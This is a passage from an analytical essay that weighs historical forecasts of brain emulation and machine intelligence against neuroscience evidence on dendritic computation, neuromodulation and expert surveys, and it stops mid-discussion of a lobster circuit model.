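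Horgan also argued that brains vary so much that findings from one may not apply to another. A patient called J.W. became mute after an operation on his left hemisphere, but thirteen years later he learned to speak using his right hemisphere. A British boy named Alex had never spoken before surgeons removed his malformed left hemisphere when he was eight. He began talking ten months later and was fluent by sixteen. Such differences would make it harder to copy a person's brain by filling gaps in the measurements with averages from other people. But the same cases support Bostrom's argument from the flexibility of the cortex.

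The philosopher Colin McGinn went further than Horgan. He argued in a 1989 paper, and for general readers in *The Mysterious Flame* (1999), that the brain produces consciousness by natural means but that human minds are not equipped to understand how. Salon's *The mysterious mind*, a favorable review of Horgan's book, mentions his label "mysterians" for people who doubt that the mind can know itself. The New Atlantis' *What Neuroscience Cannot Tell Us About Ourselves* argues that neuroscience will fail to explain consciousness, but dismisses McGinn's 1989 paper as a weak argument for that view.

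If McGinn is right, nobody will be able to explain why an emulation is or isn't conscious. This matters a great deal to a person who hopes to survive as a copy, but it has little to do with whether the copy would behave like the original, or whether some other machine could do a person's work. Evolution produced conscious brains without any understanding of consciousness, so on McGinn's own view, making a conscious brain doesn't require being able to explain it.

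### Who was interviewed, and what they were asked

Horgan wrote *The Undiscovered Mind* in response to neuroscientists who were annoyed by his previous book, *The End of Science* (1996), and protested that their field was only beginning. Reviewing the new book in *The Wilson Quarterly*, Ann Finkbeiner praised his research but noted that he had promised a mixture of hope and skepticism but given no grounds for hope. She suspected that he had gone looking for the limitations of the mind sciences and found what he was looking for.

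Jacques M. Guy, a former AI researcher, was much harsher in Times Higher Education. He said that Horgan had turned his interviewees into caricatures, and complained that the book had taught him about Goldman-Rakic's cashmere sweater but nothing substantial about her work. This is unfair to the first chapter, which describes her experiment clearly enough. Horgan had also argued that because no later theory had eliminated Freud's, the later theories were no better. By that reasoning, Guy replied, evolutionary biology is no better than creationism, since creationists still exist. He also faulted the AI chapter for not mentioning that neuroscientists are in effect reverse engineers, like hackers working out what an unfamiliar program does, which is the comparison Kurzweil's plans depended on.

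Horgan's questions matter more for the forecasts than his tone does. In the first chapter, he reports asking Fischbach about the field's greatest accomplishment, Goldman-Rakic about free will and memory-enhancing drugs, and Kandel about whether memory was nearly a solved problem. He asked Floyd Bloom, the editor of *Science*, whether neuroscience might one day validate psychoanalysis. Nothing in the chapter indicates that he asked any of them how much computing a brain does, whether anyone could copy one, or when machines might match people.

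The interviews are therefore good evidence that neuroscience in the late 1990s had no general theory of the mind. Fischbach, Kandel and LeDoux all said so, and few people were better placed to know. The interviews are poor evidence about dates, because Wiesel's figure of a century or a millennium was for comprehending the brain, he gave no reasoning for it, and he was annoyed about a political slogan at the time. Horgan also spoke mainly to prominent people and chose which remarks to print, so a reader cannot tell how common their views were. Carlsmith's later interviews about computing power have a similar weakness.

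### Kurzweil's answers to Lanier

Kurzweil explained such testimony in a July 2001 reply to Lanier's essay, which was about software more than brains. Lanier had described a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken an hour, but now it had to run overnight on a far faster machine, because the disk's capacity had grown faster than the computer's ability to read it. Many computing problems also take more than twice as long when they double in size. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these difficulties without intellectual advances that nobody could foresee.

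Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he credited to his colleague Lucas Hendrich. He argued that people immersed in a current problem's difficulties fail to see where their field is going, and he expected some neurobiologists to be just as shortsighted about the brain. His main example was the human genome. By his account, biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it could not believe that anyone would finish in fifteen years.

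The arithmetic works if speed doubles annually. A project that reads one ten-thousandth of the total in its first year would then finish in its fourteenth, while at a constant speed it would take 10,000 years. The biochemists were wrong by a huge factor because they didn't allow for exponential growth, and people who judge brain scanning by the current speed of microscopes could make the same mistake.

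But the analogy fits scanning much better than understanding. When the genome project began, biologists knew that DNA is written in four chemical letters and that their job was to read them in order. Each year they could say what fraction was complete. Nobody had a comparable list of what to record from a brain, or could measure what fraction of its workings had been explained. Kurzweil claimed that scanning capacity was doubling every year and that knowledge of neurons was growing rapidly, but only the first claim gives a rate that can be used to calculate a date. Both he and Horgan had also chosen examples that suited their arguments, Kurzweil a project that succeeded and Horgan two that disappointed people.

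Kurzweil granted that software was improving more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a given sum buys doubled about every year. At those rates, hardware would improve about 500,000-fold between 2001 and 2020, and programmers would become about 28 times as productive by 2030. These figures support Lanier's complaint that software lags behind hardware. Kurzweil answered that programmers would take the brain's methods from neuroscience instead of writing intelligence line by line. Many of those methods organize themselves, as artificial neural networks do when they learn from examples. He expected a $1,000 machine with the necessary power by 2020, the software by about 2030, and detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also said that reverse engineering the brain was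 not the only route to AI.

Kurzweil's evidence that the work was feasible came mainly from Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. According to Kurzweil, speech recognition programs that used Watts's models could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier programs could not do. Engineers did learn something useful from the brain in this case, but the early stages of hearing, like the retina, were among the parts whose function people understood best.

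### The size of the genome

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated, because the genome is small. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million bytes of useful information, smaller than Microsoft Word. He calculated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains, so the genome cannot list them. He concluded that it must specify processes that begin with partly random wiring, which experience then organizes.

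The million-to-one ratio is about right for the full genome. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of the neurons that 100 trillion connections lead to would take up nearly 5 × 10^14 bytes. That is about 600,000 times the size of the full genome and 20 million times the size of the compressed one.

In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked the genome argument on his blog, objecting that the genome is not a program for a brain. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms through a long series of interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings as an embryo develops. Kurzweil had already said in 2001 that the genome specifies processes and not a finished brain, so the objection does not refute the claim that people inherit a fairly small amount of information. It does undermine the inference that a small genome makes the engineering easy. The genome needs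 a living cell to carry out its instructions, and its byte count leaves out the cell's physics and chemistry. Growing a brain from its genome in software would require simulating that chemistry, which takes far more computing than simulating neurons and their impulses.

A short description can also be very hard to find. If the brain's learning rules would fit into a few million bytes, that is encouraging for someone looking for them, but they would still not know where to look or how long the search would take. The argument modestly supports Bostrom's hope that AI needs only a few basic principles. It does not support the idea that a particular person could be copied, because by Kurzweil's own calculation nearly all the information in an adult's wiring is absent from the genome, and anyone making the copy would have to measure it.

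### A survey that asked about emulation

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of neuroscientists about copying in 2000. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie later did so for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Between August and October 2024, they emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 33 responses from the memory researchers and 279 from the conference group, and 230 of these 312 people finished the survey.

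The survey set a strict standard for emulation: nobody could tell the copy's behavior from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
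| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are rough because the only choices after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Still, the median respondent expected a human emulation about a century after Kurzweil expected the software of human intelligence, and expected even a worm emulation fifteen years after Kurzweil's date. The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because his scenario did not require an indistinguishable copy of an individual. Few respondents thought human emulation was impossible, and only about 10% gave it less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

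About 70% of the respondents surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strength, rather than molecular detail within cells. Yet a majority said that extracting a memory would require reading at least some individual biomolecules. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Memory researchers have not agreed on an equivalent unit, so Kurzweil's comparison with the genome project still fits scanning a brain better than it fits the rest of the work needed to copy one.

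Two other questions bear on the variation between brains that worried Horgan. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers with a perfectly preserved animal brain, who knew from other animals how each type of cell behaves, could in theory build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* described the 40% as the chance of one day emulating a human brain, but the question concerned what a preserved brain contains, not whether anybody would manage to build the emulation.

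The results also allow a crude test of engineer's pessimism. If Kurzweil was right about specialists, the people who work most closely on memory should be the most doubtful. The memory researchers gave a lower median chance than the conference group that someone could decode memories from a preserved brain, 30% against 50%, but there were only 33 memory researchers and the difference was not statistically significant. Laboratory researchers and theorists did not differ clearly either, and respondents' ratings of their own expertise in memory were almost unrelated to their answers to that question. Working closely on memory may make people somewhat more pessimistic, but this survey is too small to establish it.

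The survey also has a selection problem, since only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded. The invitation described it only as a survey on the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 or $20 for completing it, which should have limited the number who took part because they already cared about emulation. The researchers were not neutral, since Zeleznikow-Johnston had published a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death* and Kendziorra worked at the European Biostasis Foundation. They published the full questionnaire, so readers can check its wording, which they can't do with Horgan's interviews. They did not ask when machines would match human abilities by other means, so the dates in the table are forecasts only for emulation.

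## Experiments on dendrites: how much one neuron computes

Merkle, Bostrom and others who based their estimates on synapse counts assumed that a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. By 2000 neuroscientists had good evidence that dendrites also process signals before the cell fires. This matters to the forecasts only if reproducing that processing takes a lot of computing, which depends heavily on how one models the neuron. One model raises Merkle's estimate about sevenfold, and another raises it 200,000-fold.

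### The neuron as an adding device

The simple model gives each synapse a weight, which is positive if its signals push the cell toward firing and negative if they hold it back. Let x be 1 for a synapse that has just received a signal and 0 for one that hasn't. The neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

The forecasters counted signals because they assumed a neuron performs one addition for each signal it receives. Neuroscientists call this model a point neuron, because the position of a synapse on the cell makes no difference in it.

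The model would be nearly right if dendrites were passive cables. Neuroscientists traditionally saw them that way, according to the review *Local processors* (2026). In a passive dendrite, signals fade on their way to the cell body and add up there, so a distant synapse has a smaller weight. Even then the signals do not add perfectly, because two inputs close together can interfere with each other, but real dendrites depart from the model in larger ways.

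Dendrites contain channels that open when the voltage rises and let charged atoms flow in. If enough of them open, the dendrite produces its own impulse, which may stay within one branch and never reach the axon. Many synapses also have NMDA receptors, proteins that respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate but pass little current unless the voltage around them is already raised. Synapses that are active together on one stretch of dendrite therefore help open one another's receptors, and their combined effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

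Impulses also travel backward, whereas in the simple model signals go only one way. When a neuron fires, the impulse starts near the beginning of the axon and spreads into the dendrites as well as down the axon. In the dendrites, it lets in calcium. *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals* (2026) explains that the timing of this calcium relative to a synapse's own input helps determine whether the synapse becomes stronger or weaker.

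### What neuroscientists knew around 2000

In 1999 Matthew Larkum and colleagues published recordings from layer 5 pyramidal cells, the main output neurons of the cortex. These cells have a long dendrite that reaches up toward the brain's surface. The researchers put one electrode on the cell body and two on the long dendrite, and imitated a synaptic input to the dendrite's far end that was too weak to make the cell fire. When this input coincided with a single impulse traveling back from the cell body, the dendrite produced a calcium impulse and the axon fired a burst of impulses instead of just one. Inhibiting the dendrite could prevent the burst. In the simple model, such a weak and distant input would barely matter.

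Koch and Segev (2000), in *The role of single neurons in information processing*, described how such findings had changed specialists' view of the neuron from a simple adder with a threshold to "a much more sophisticated processor with mixed analog-digital logic". This is a good summary of expert opinion at the time, but it includes no estimate of how many operations per second the processor performs.

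Carlsmith reports that Koch, in his textbook *Biophysics of Computation* (1999), doubted that a quantity such as a neuron's voltage could take more than about 100 values distinguishable from background noise, or 6 to 7 bits. If so, a neuron may combine its inputs in complicated ways, but a computer would not need very precise arithmetic to simulate it.

Bartlett Mel of the University of Southern California looked for a short description of what the dendrites do. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories. They activated dozens of synapses in varied arrangements across the dendrites, recorded how fast the modeled cell fired, and found that a simple formula predicted the rate. The formula has two stages:

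1. Each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. Weak input produces little output, stronger input produces a steep rise, and very strong input reaches a ceiling.
2. The cell body adds up the outputs of the branches, and the total determines how fast the cell fires.

According to Carlsmith, the two-stage formula explained 94% of the variation in the modeled cell's responses, while a one-stage formula explained 82%. The branches therefore accounted for two-thirds of the variation that the one-stage formula missed, but that formula missed only 18% of the total.

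Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004), in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, then tested the idea on real neurons from rat cortex. They placed two stimulating electrodes beside thin dendrites, used each alone and then both together, and compared the joint response with the sum of the two separate responses. When both electrodes were on the same branch, a few hundredths of a millimeter apart, weak inputs added. Above a certain strength, the joint response averaged more than twice the sum, and very strong inputs gave slightly less than the sum. When the electrodes were on different branches, the responses added almost exactly over most of the range.

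These results matched Mel's model, which had predicted an S-shaped curve within branches and plain addition between them. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors abolished the extra response in seven of ten neurons and greatly reduced it in the other three. The effect persisted when the two inputs arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart.

The experiment is strong evidence because its result was predicted beforehand and could not have come from a device that only adds its inputs. But the experimenters chose which synapses to activate. The effect matters in a living brain only if related signals tend to arrive on the same branch at about the same time, and whether they do is much harder to observe.

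### A task that one adding unit cannot do

Suppose a neuron receives four inputs, for red, square, green and circle. The synapses for red and square are on one branch, and those for green and circle are on another. Each input alone raises the voltage at the cell body by 3 millivolts, and the cell fires when the total rise reaches 10. These numbers are invented, but the behavior follows the pattern Polsky and colleagues found.

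If the inputs for red and square arrive together, they trigger a local impulse in their branch and raise the cell body's voltage by, say, 15 millivolts, so the cell fires. The inputs for green and circle do the same on the other branch. But a red circle or a green square activates only one synapse on each branch, so the two effects just add, to 6 millivolts, and the cell stays silent.

A unit that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ cannot respond to red squares and green circles without also responding to red circles or green squares. If its weights for red, square, green and circle are r, s, g and c, then firing for the first two objects requires r + s ≥ θ and g + c ≥ θ, so the four weights must total at least 2θ. Not firing for the other two requires r + c < θ and g + s < θ, so the same weights must total less than 2θ, which is a contradiction.

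Three adding units can easily do this task. One detects red with square, another detects green with circle, and a third fires if either of the first two does. The dendrites in this example therefore let one cell do the work of a network of three simple units.

### Human dendrites

Almost all of this evidence came from rodents until experimenters recorded from human dendrites. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, credit two groups with the first such recordings from the cortex. One group, Gidon and colleagues, studied pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex and found a kind of calcium impulse that nobody had described before (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). They identified it by showing that the impulses continued when they stopped sodium from entering the dendrites but ceased when they blocked calcium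 (Medical Xpress, 2020).

An ordinary branch responds more strongly as its input grows, up to a ceiling, but these dendrites could respond to a moderate input and fall silent when it became stronger. A branch that behaves this way can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds its weighted inputs can't do this, because if each input alone reaches a positive threshold, the two together must exceed it. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024) points out that this was a famous limitation of perceptrons, the earliest artificial neural networks, and that researchers long thought overcoming it required a network with several layers.

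The result received prominent news coverage. The experiments established the calcium impulse, but the XOR operation came from a computer model that the group built to match it. In that model, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), only the upper dendrite computed XOR. The cell body computed OR, so the neuron's output did not simply repeat the dendrite's.

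The tissue came from people who needed brain surgery for epilepsy, so the disease may have changed the cells. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* notes that the impulses also appeared in slices from tumor patients, so epilepsy alone probably doesn't explain them. Larkum, who also worked on this study, told reporters that almost nothing was known about the same dendrites in other species. According to ECN Berlin, he also said researchers did not know how the dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

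Later modeling supports the mechanism under certain conditions. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) simulated a dendrite with and without the calcium channels. Without them, voltage rose with input until it leveled off. With them, increasing input first set off calcium impulses, but the response did not keep rising with the input. As the title indicates, the XOR operation depended on how the inputs were spread out in time. The simulation is a useful check on the reasoning, but because it assumes the channels are present, it can't provide independent evidence that human dendrites compute XOR.

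Human neurons may also have more branches that work independently. The 2025 review reports simulations in which a human upper-layer cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA impulses at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. That makes the human cell a somewhat larger two-layer network, but it changes the count by far less than a factor of a thousand.

### A network that imitates one neuron

The largest estimates come from a different kind of test. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked how big an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one cortical neuron. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and its firing times to the millisecond. The work appeared in a journal in 2021 as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial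 neural networks*.

One artificial unit was enough to imitate a point neuron. The detailed cell without NMDA receptors needed a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), and according to Carlsmith, 128 units in that layer were enough. With the NMDA receptors added, the network needed seven layers of 128 channels each, and it predicted 94.6% of the variation in voltage. So most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, and much less from the cell's branching shape and other ion channels.

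Running the seven-layer network is expensive. Carlsmith worked out the cost for each millisecond of simulated time:

- The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which makes about 5.7 million multiplications.
- The other six layers add about 3.4 million.
- Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is nearly 20 million operations per millisecond, or about 2 × 10^10 per second.

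For 100 billion neurons, the figure is 2 × 10^21 operations per second.

There are good reasons to think that this is much too high. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper limit, since they had not tried every design and a smaller one might do the same job. They also required precise predictions of both voltage and firing, which a brain may not need, and they imitated a model rather than a living cell. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues that used a different detailed model and gave it input patterns like those in a living brain. Adding up the inputs and applying one curve to the total predicted the model cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different cells and different inputs, but the random input in the first may bring out complexities that realistic input seldom does.

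The thermodynamic limit gives another reason for doubt. A brain that performed 2 × 10^21 irreversible operations per second would be running at between a tenth and a third of the limit calculated for its 20 watts. Nerve impulses are far less efficient than that. The network is probably large more because the cell is hard to imitate with ordinary artificial units than because the cell does so much useful computing.

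A neuron can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith remarks that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody can use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which was to teach a real pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's technical advisers, was very skeptical that it would work.

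In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) used the learning rule for a simple perceptron to train a detailed model of the same type of cell, including its complicated dendrites. The modeled cell could learn to sort patterns into two groups, in tests with up to 2,000 patterns. So a neuron that is very hard to imitate exactly can still work as a simple adding unit.

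### How much dendrites add to a synapse count

If branches behave as Mel's formula describes, they need not add much computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions plus about 10 operations for the threshold, or about 1,010. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own S-shaped curve, raises the total to about 1,120, an increase of 11%. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, it can't have more branches of this kind than inputs, so the increase can't exceed a factor of about 11.

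That calculation counts operations for every input at every time step, while the forecasters counted them only when a signal arrived. A branch's voltage changes between signals, so a cautious programmer might recalculate it every millisecond even when nothing arrives. The table below shows how this would change the published counts, assuming 100 billion neurons with 50 branches each and 11 operations to update a branch. The updates add 5.5 × 10^16 operations per second, whatever the firing rate. The last column instead replaces each neuron with the seven-layer network.

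| Synapse count | Original ops | Multiplier with 50 branches per neuron | Multiplier with a seven-layer network per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^16 | 6.5 | 200,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 3.8 | 100,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 1.2 | 8,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2020, at one operation per signal | 10^13 to 10^15 | 56 to 5,500 | 2 million to 200 million |

The multipliers for branches vary so much because the original counts do. Carlsmith assumed that neurons fire once a second or less, so his count is low and adding the branches multiplies it by a large factor. The forecasters' high firing rates had already inflated their counts, so the branches multiply them by less. The totals vary much less than the multipliers. With the branches included, all four rows come to between 5 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17, near the top of the range that the forecasters had published. These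 totals would be lower if a program could update branches only when signals arrive.

The result scales with the number of branches, which is a guess. One of Carlsmith's interviewees recalled Mel suggesting that about five units per neuron would be enough, which would cut the added computation to a tenth. A thousand units would raise it to about 10^18. Several of the experts expected a small number to be enough, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not accept that treating dendrites as small networks settles the question.

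With the doubling times used earlier, the seven-layer figure would put hardware parity about 18 to 26 years later than Merkle's estimate, and the branch model would put it about three or four years later.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection in the note where he cites Koch's 1997 work and allows a factor of ten for updating a simulation every millisecond. He made an exception for a few special jobs that might need finer timing, such as locating sounds by comparing input from the two ears. This exception was sensible, since some sensory neurons, including those that barn owls use to locate sounds, do time their impulses to a fraction of a millisecond.

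He pointed out that the allowance would leave his lower figure unchanged, because that came from Moravec's retina calculation.

The reply deals with when signals arrive better than with what a dendrite does to them. Bostrom mentions the dendritic tree only as a place where inputs combine over time, and he gives no estimate for branches that produce their own impulses. His tenfold allowance is still big enough for Mel's version of the neuron. It raises 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^18, which is about eight times what the branch model in the table requires but too small for the seven-layer network by a factor of 800.

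He also gave a broader answer that did not rely on any estimate of a neuron's complexity. He argued that neuroscientists can use unlimited computing power on one cell because they want to model its chemistry and electricity in detail, but someone building an intelligent machine needs only the features that affect what the whole network can do. He thought intelligent networks could probably use many different kinds of unit, with different response curves and delays.

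### Do neurons do this, and does intelligence need it?

The experiments answer the first question fairly well. Dendrites of pyramidal cells produce local impulses and combine nearby inputs differently from distant ones. In *Challenging the point neuron dogma*, Tzilivaki and colleagues (2019) argued from detailed models that fast-spiking basket cells, which inhibit their neighbors, also process signals in two stages.

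This activity seems to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites measurements that Moore and colleagues published in 2017, in which dendrites produced impulses five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often while the animal explored. Impulses use a lot of energy, so animals would be unlikely to keep producing so many if the impulses had no use. But that use may be modest, because some active channels in dendrites may mainly boost signals from distant synapses that would otherwise fade, making the neuron behave more like a simple adding device.

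Recording from a neuron can't show whether a machine needs dendritic computation. To find out, researchers have to build a machine without it and test what the machine can do, or work out what the dendrites contribute to a task and look for another way to achieve it. They have done the latter for a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a program can do directly without simulating ion channels. For most cells in the human cortex, nobody knows the task, so nobody can say how much of the dendrites' behavior a simpler program could leave out.

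The findings are a harder problem for brain emulation. In the example with the red square, moving one synapse to the other branch would change which objects the cell responds to, even though the same neurons would still be connected, so a list of which neurons connect to which would not be enough to copy the cell. Merkle's plan to image the brain with molecular precision would at least record where each synapse is. Copying the cell would also require knowing how many channels of each type every branch contains and how they behave. To keep learning, the copy would have to reproduce the impulses that travel back into the dendrites.

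## Chemical signaling and whether it can be copied

An impulse in a dendrite acts directly on one neuron, but some chemical signals affect large numbers of neurons for seconds or hours. Ray based much of his case against Kurzweil on these signals. He argued that nobody could copy a brain into a computer, however fast, because the two are made of different materials.

### Ray's argument

Ray noted that Kurzweil's proposal to recreate a scanned brain on a "neural computer" did not make clear whether he meant a program that simulates a brain or actual silicon neurons, wired together like the originals. From the context he took it to mean silicon neurons. He then made three points against it:

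- The brain's chemical signals range from tiny packets of neurotransmitter delivered to one synapse to hormones in the blood and nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue. Many others fall somewhere between.
- The parts that process information are often the same parts that keep the brain alive. Blood vessels feed the tissue, but they also deliver hormones. A neuron's membrane holds the cell together, but it also carries the nerve impulse.
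- The brain works as it does because of the properties of these chemicals. Metal and silicon have other properties, so a metallic copy would be an intricate sculpture that did nothing like what a brain does.

Ray's second point responds to Kurzweil's remark that much of a neuron's structure only keeps the cell intact and alive. Ray's examples show that some parts both maintain the cell and carry signals, but a copy does not have to reproduce both functions. A simulation has to represent how voltage spreads along the membrane, but not how the membrane keeps the cell's contents from leaking out, because a simulated cell has no physical contents.

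Ray also thought a metallic copy could work, but engineers would have to find out what each neural part does and then invent a device that does the same. He thought this would take a deep understanding of the brain, whereas Kurzweil had presented copying as a way to avoid needing one. This is a better objection than the one about materials because it depends on what people know rather than on the properties of silicon.

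### A copy in software

Ray asked how anyone could copy a serotonin molecule into silicon. A program would instead store the concentration of serotonin near a cell and a rule for how the cell's receptors respond to it. Silicon's chemical properties don't matter here, just as a computer's mass doesn't matter when it calculates a planet's orbit.

Somebody still has to discover the correct rule. Ray's question about the body also still applies. A simulated brain needs input from senses and glands, so the programmer has to simulate those too or provide a substitute.

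Kurzweil's remarks at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) partly answer the complaint about understanding. He said that copying a brain would require people to understand its local processes but not necessarily how the whole works, and he expected this to be possible by 2035. He listed neurotransmitter concentrations, along with connections, among the things that store a person's skills, memories and personality, so he did not think a wiring diagram was enough. He and Ray disagreed about how hard the local processes would be to understand.

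Kurzweil answered Ray in the same book, in a chapter called "What Turing Fallacy?". He also discussed hormones in an April 2002 exchange with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who had bet him that no computer would pass for human in typed conversation by 2029. Kapor raised the brain's close interaction with the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones, in *Why I Think I Will Win*. Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that this system is "orders of magnitude simpler" than the brain's neural processes and carries very little information per second.

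He gave no figures, but the second claim is easy to check roughly. If the blood carries 100 hormones, each at one of 100 distinguishable levels, and every level changes once a second, which is faster than most hormones change, they carry about 700 bits per second. Bostrom's inputs give 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second for synapses. But a signal that carries little information can have complicated effects. A hormone may affect different types of cell differently, and a copy has to reproduce all those effects.

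In the same reply, Kurzweil said that digital machines can emulate analog methods but that analog hardware is several orders of magnitude more efficient. He expected future machines to use analog hardware, so Ray had some reason to read the proposal as one for special hardware.

Kurzweil gave a more general answer in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), which Ray could not attend. He saw nothing in biological systems that nonbiological ones could not emulate, and cited cochlear implants and an implant for Parkinson's disease as early cases of machines replacing neural tissue. The Parkinson's example is weaker than it sounds, because the implant does not replace the dopamine-making cells that the disease kills. It relieves some symptoms by sending electrical pulses into the brain, but does not do everything that the dopamine did.

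### An electronic neuron in a lobster

At the symposium, Kurzweil described better evidence from the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego, where researchers had replaced some of an animal's neurons with electronic ones and the network kept working. He was apparently referring to work on the California spiny lobster. He did not think the experiments were definitive, but he took them to suggest that the models were pretty close.

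Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, describe the lobster experiment. Fourteen neurons control the muscles that move shredded food out of the lobster's stomach. The researchers recorded the voltages of many of these neurons in isolation and found that three or four variables were enough to describe how each voltage changed. They built an analog circuit that solves three equations, for the cell's voltage and for a fast and a slow current across its membrane. In the spring of 1999 they deliberately damaged one neuron, and the others began to oscillate so irregularly that the muscles could not have used their signals. When the researchers connected the circuit in its place, normal activity returned.

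In *Lobster uploads (!!)*, Yudkowsky (1999) forwarded a news report of the experiment to a mailing list. The report said the parts cost $7.50 and contrasted the three variables with the hundreds in the cell's detailed biology. Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI, called the experiment a "Moravec Transfer", after Moravec's imagined operation in which a surgeon replaces a brain piece by piece with a computer simulation.

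The lobster experiment contradicts, for one neuron and one function, Ray's claim that a copy in metallic materials "could not possibly have the same function". But it fits his account of how such a copy could work, since Abarbanel and Selverston needed an intense period of modeling before they knew what to build.

But the electronic neuron copied only the cell's electrical behavior. Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000) say in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* that they designed their electronic neurons to reproduce the voltage oscillations of isolated cells. Such a circuit has no receptors. Serotonin could change how the lobster's living neurons behave, but it would not affect the electronic one unless someone had added a chemical sensor and a rule for responding to its readings.

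### The same wiring under different chemicals

The lobster's neurons belong to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. It is one of the best places to study neuromodulation because its connections are known and its output is easy to recognize. The San Diego team worked on one part of that output, the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order.

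When Eve Marder of Brandeis University began her career, neuroscientists widely assumed that a hard-wired circuit produces one predictable pattern. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, she set out to identify all the chemicals that the ganglion's neurons use to communicate, and found that the circuit changed its activity in direct response to neuromodulators.

More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. If each is either present or absent, there are over a billion combinations. Many of these probably have similar effects, but there are too many to test them all. The paper's experiments tested four substances, including serotonin, on ganglia cut off from the rest of the nervous system to minimize interference from the animal's own modulators.

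A modulator can also have several effects at one connection. The title of a 1998 paper by Ayali, Johnson and Harris-Warrick, listed in NJIT's *Welcome to the STG Library*, states that dopamine independently modulates two kinds of inhibition at single synapses in the lobster's pyloric network. One kind follows nerve impulses, while the other varies smoothly with the sending cell's voltage. Describing such a synapse would take more than one number for its strength and more than one for dopamine's effect on it.

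### Different circuits with the same rhythm

These findings suggest that a copy needs many exact measurements, but other work on the same ganglion suggests that less exact ones may be enough. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified computer model of the pyloric circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each neuron, differing in their ion channels, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

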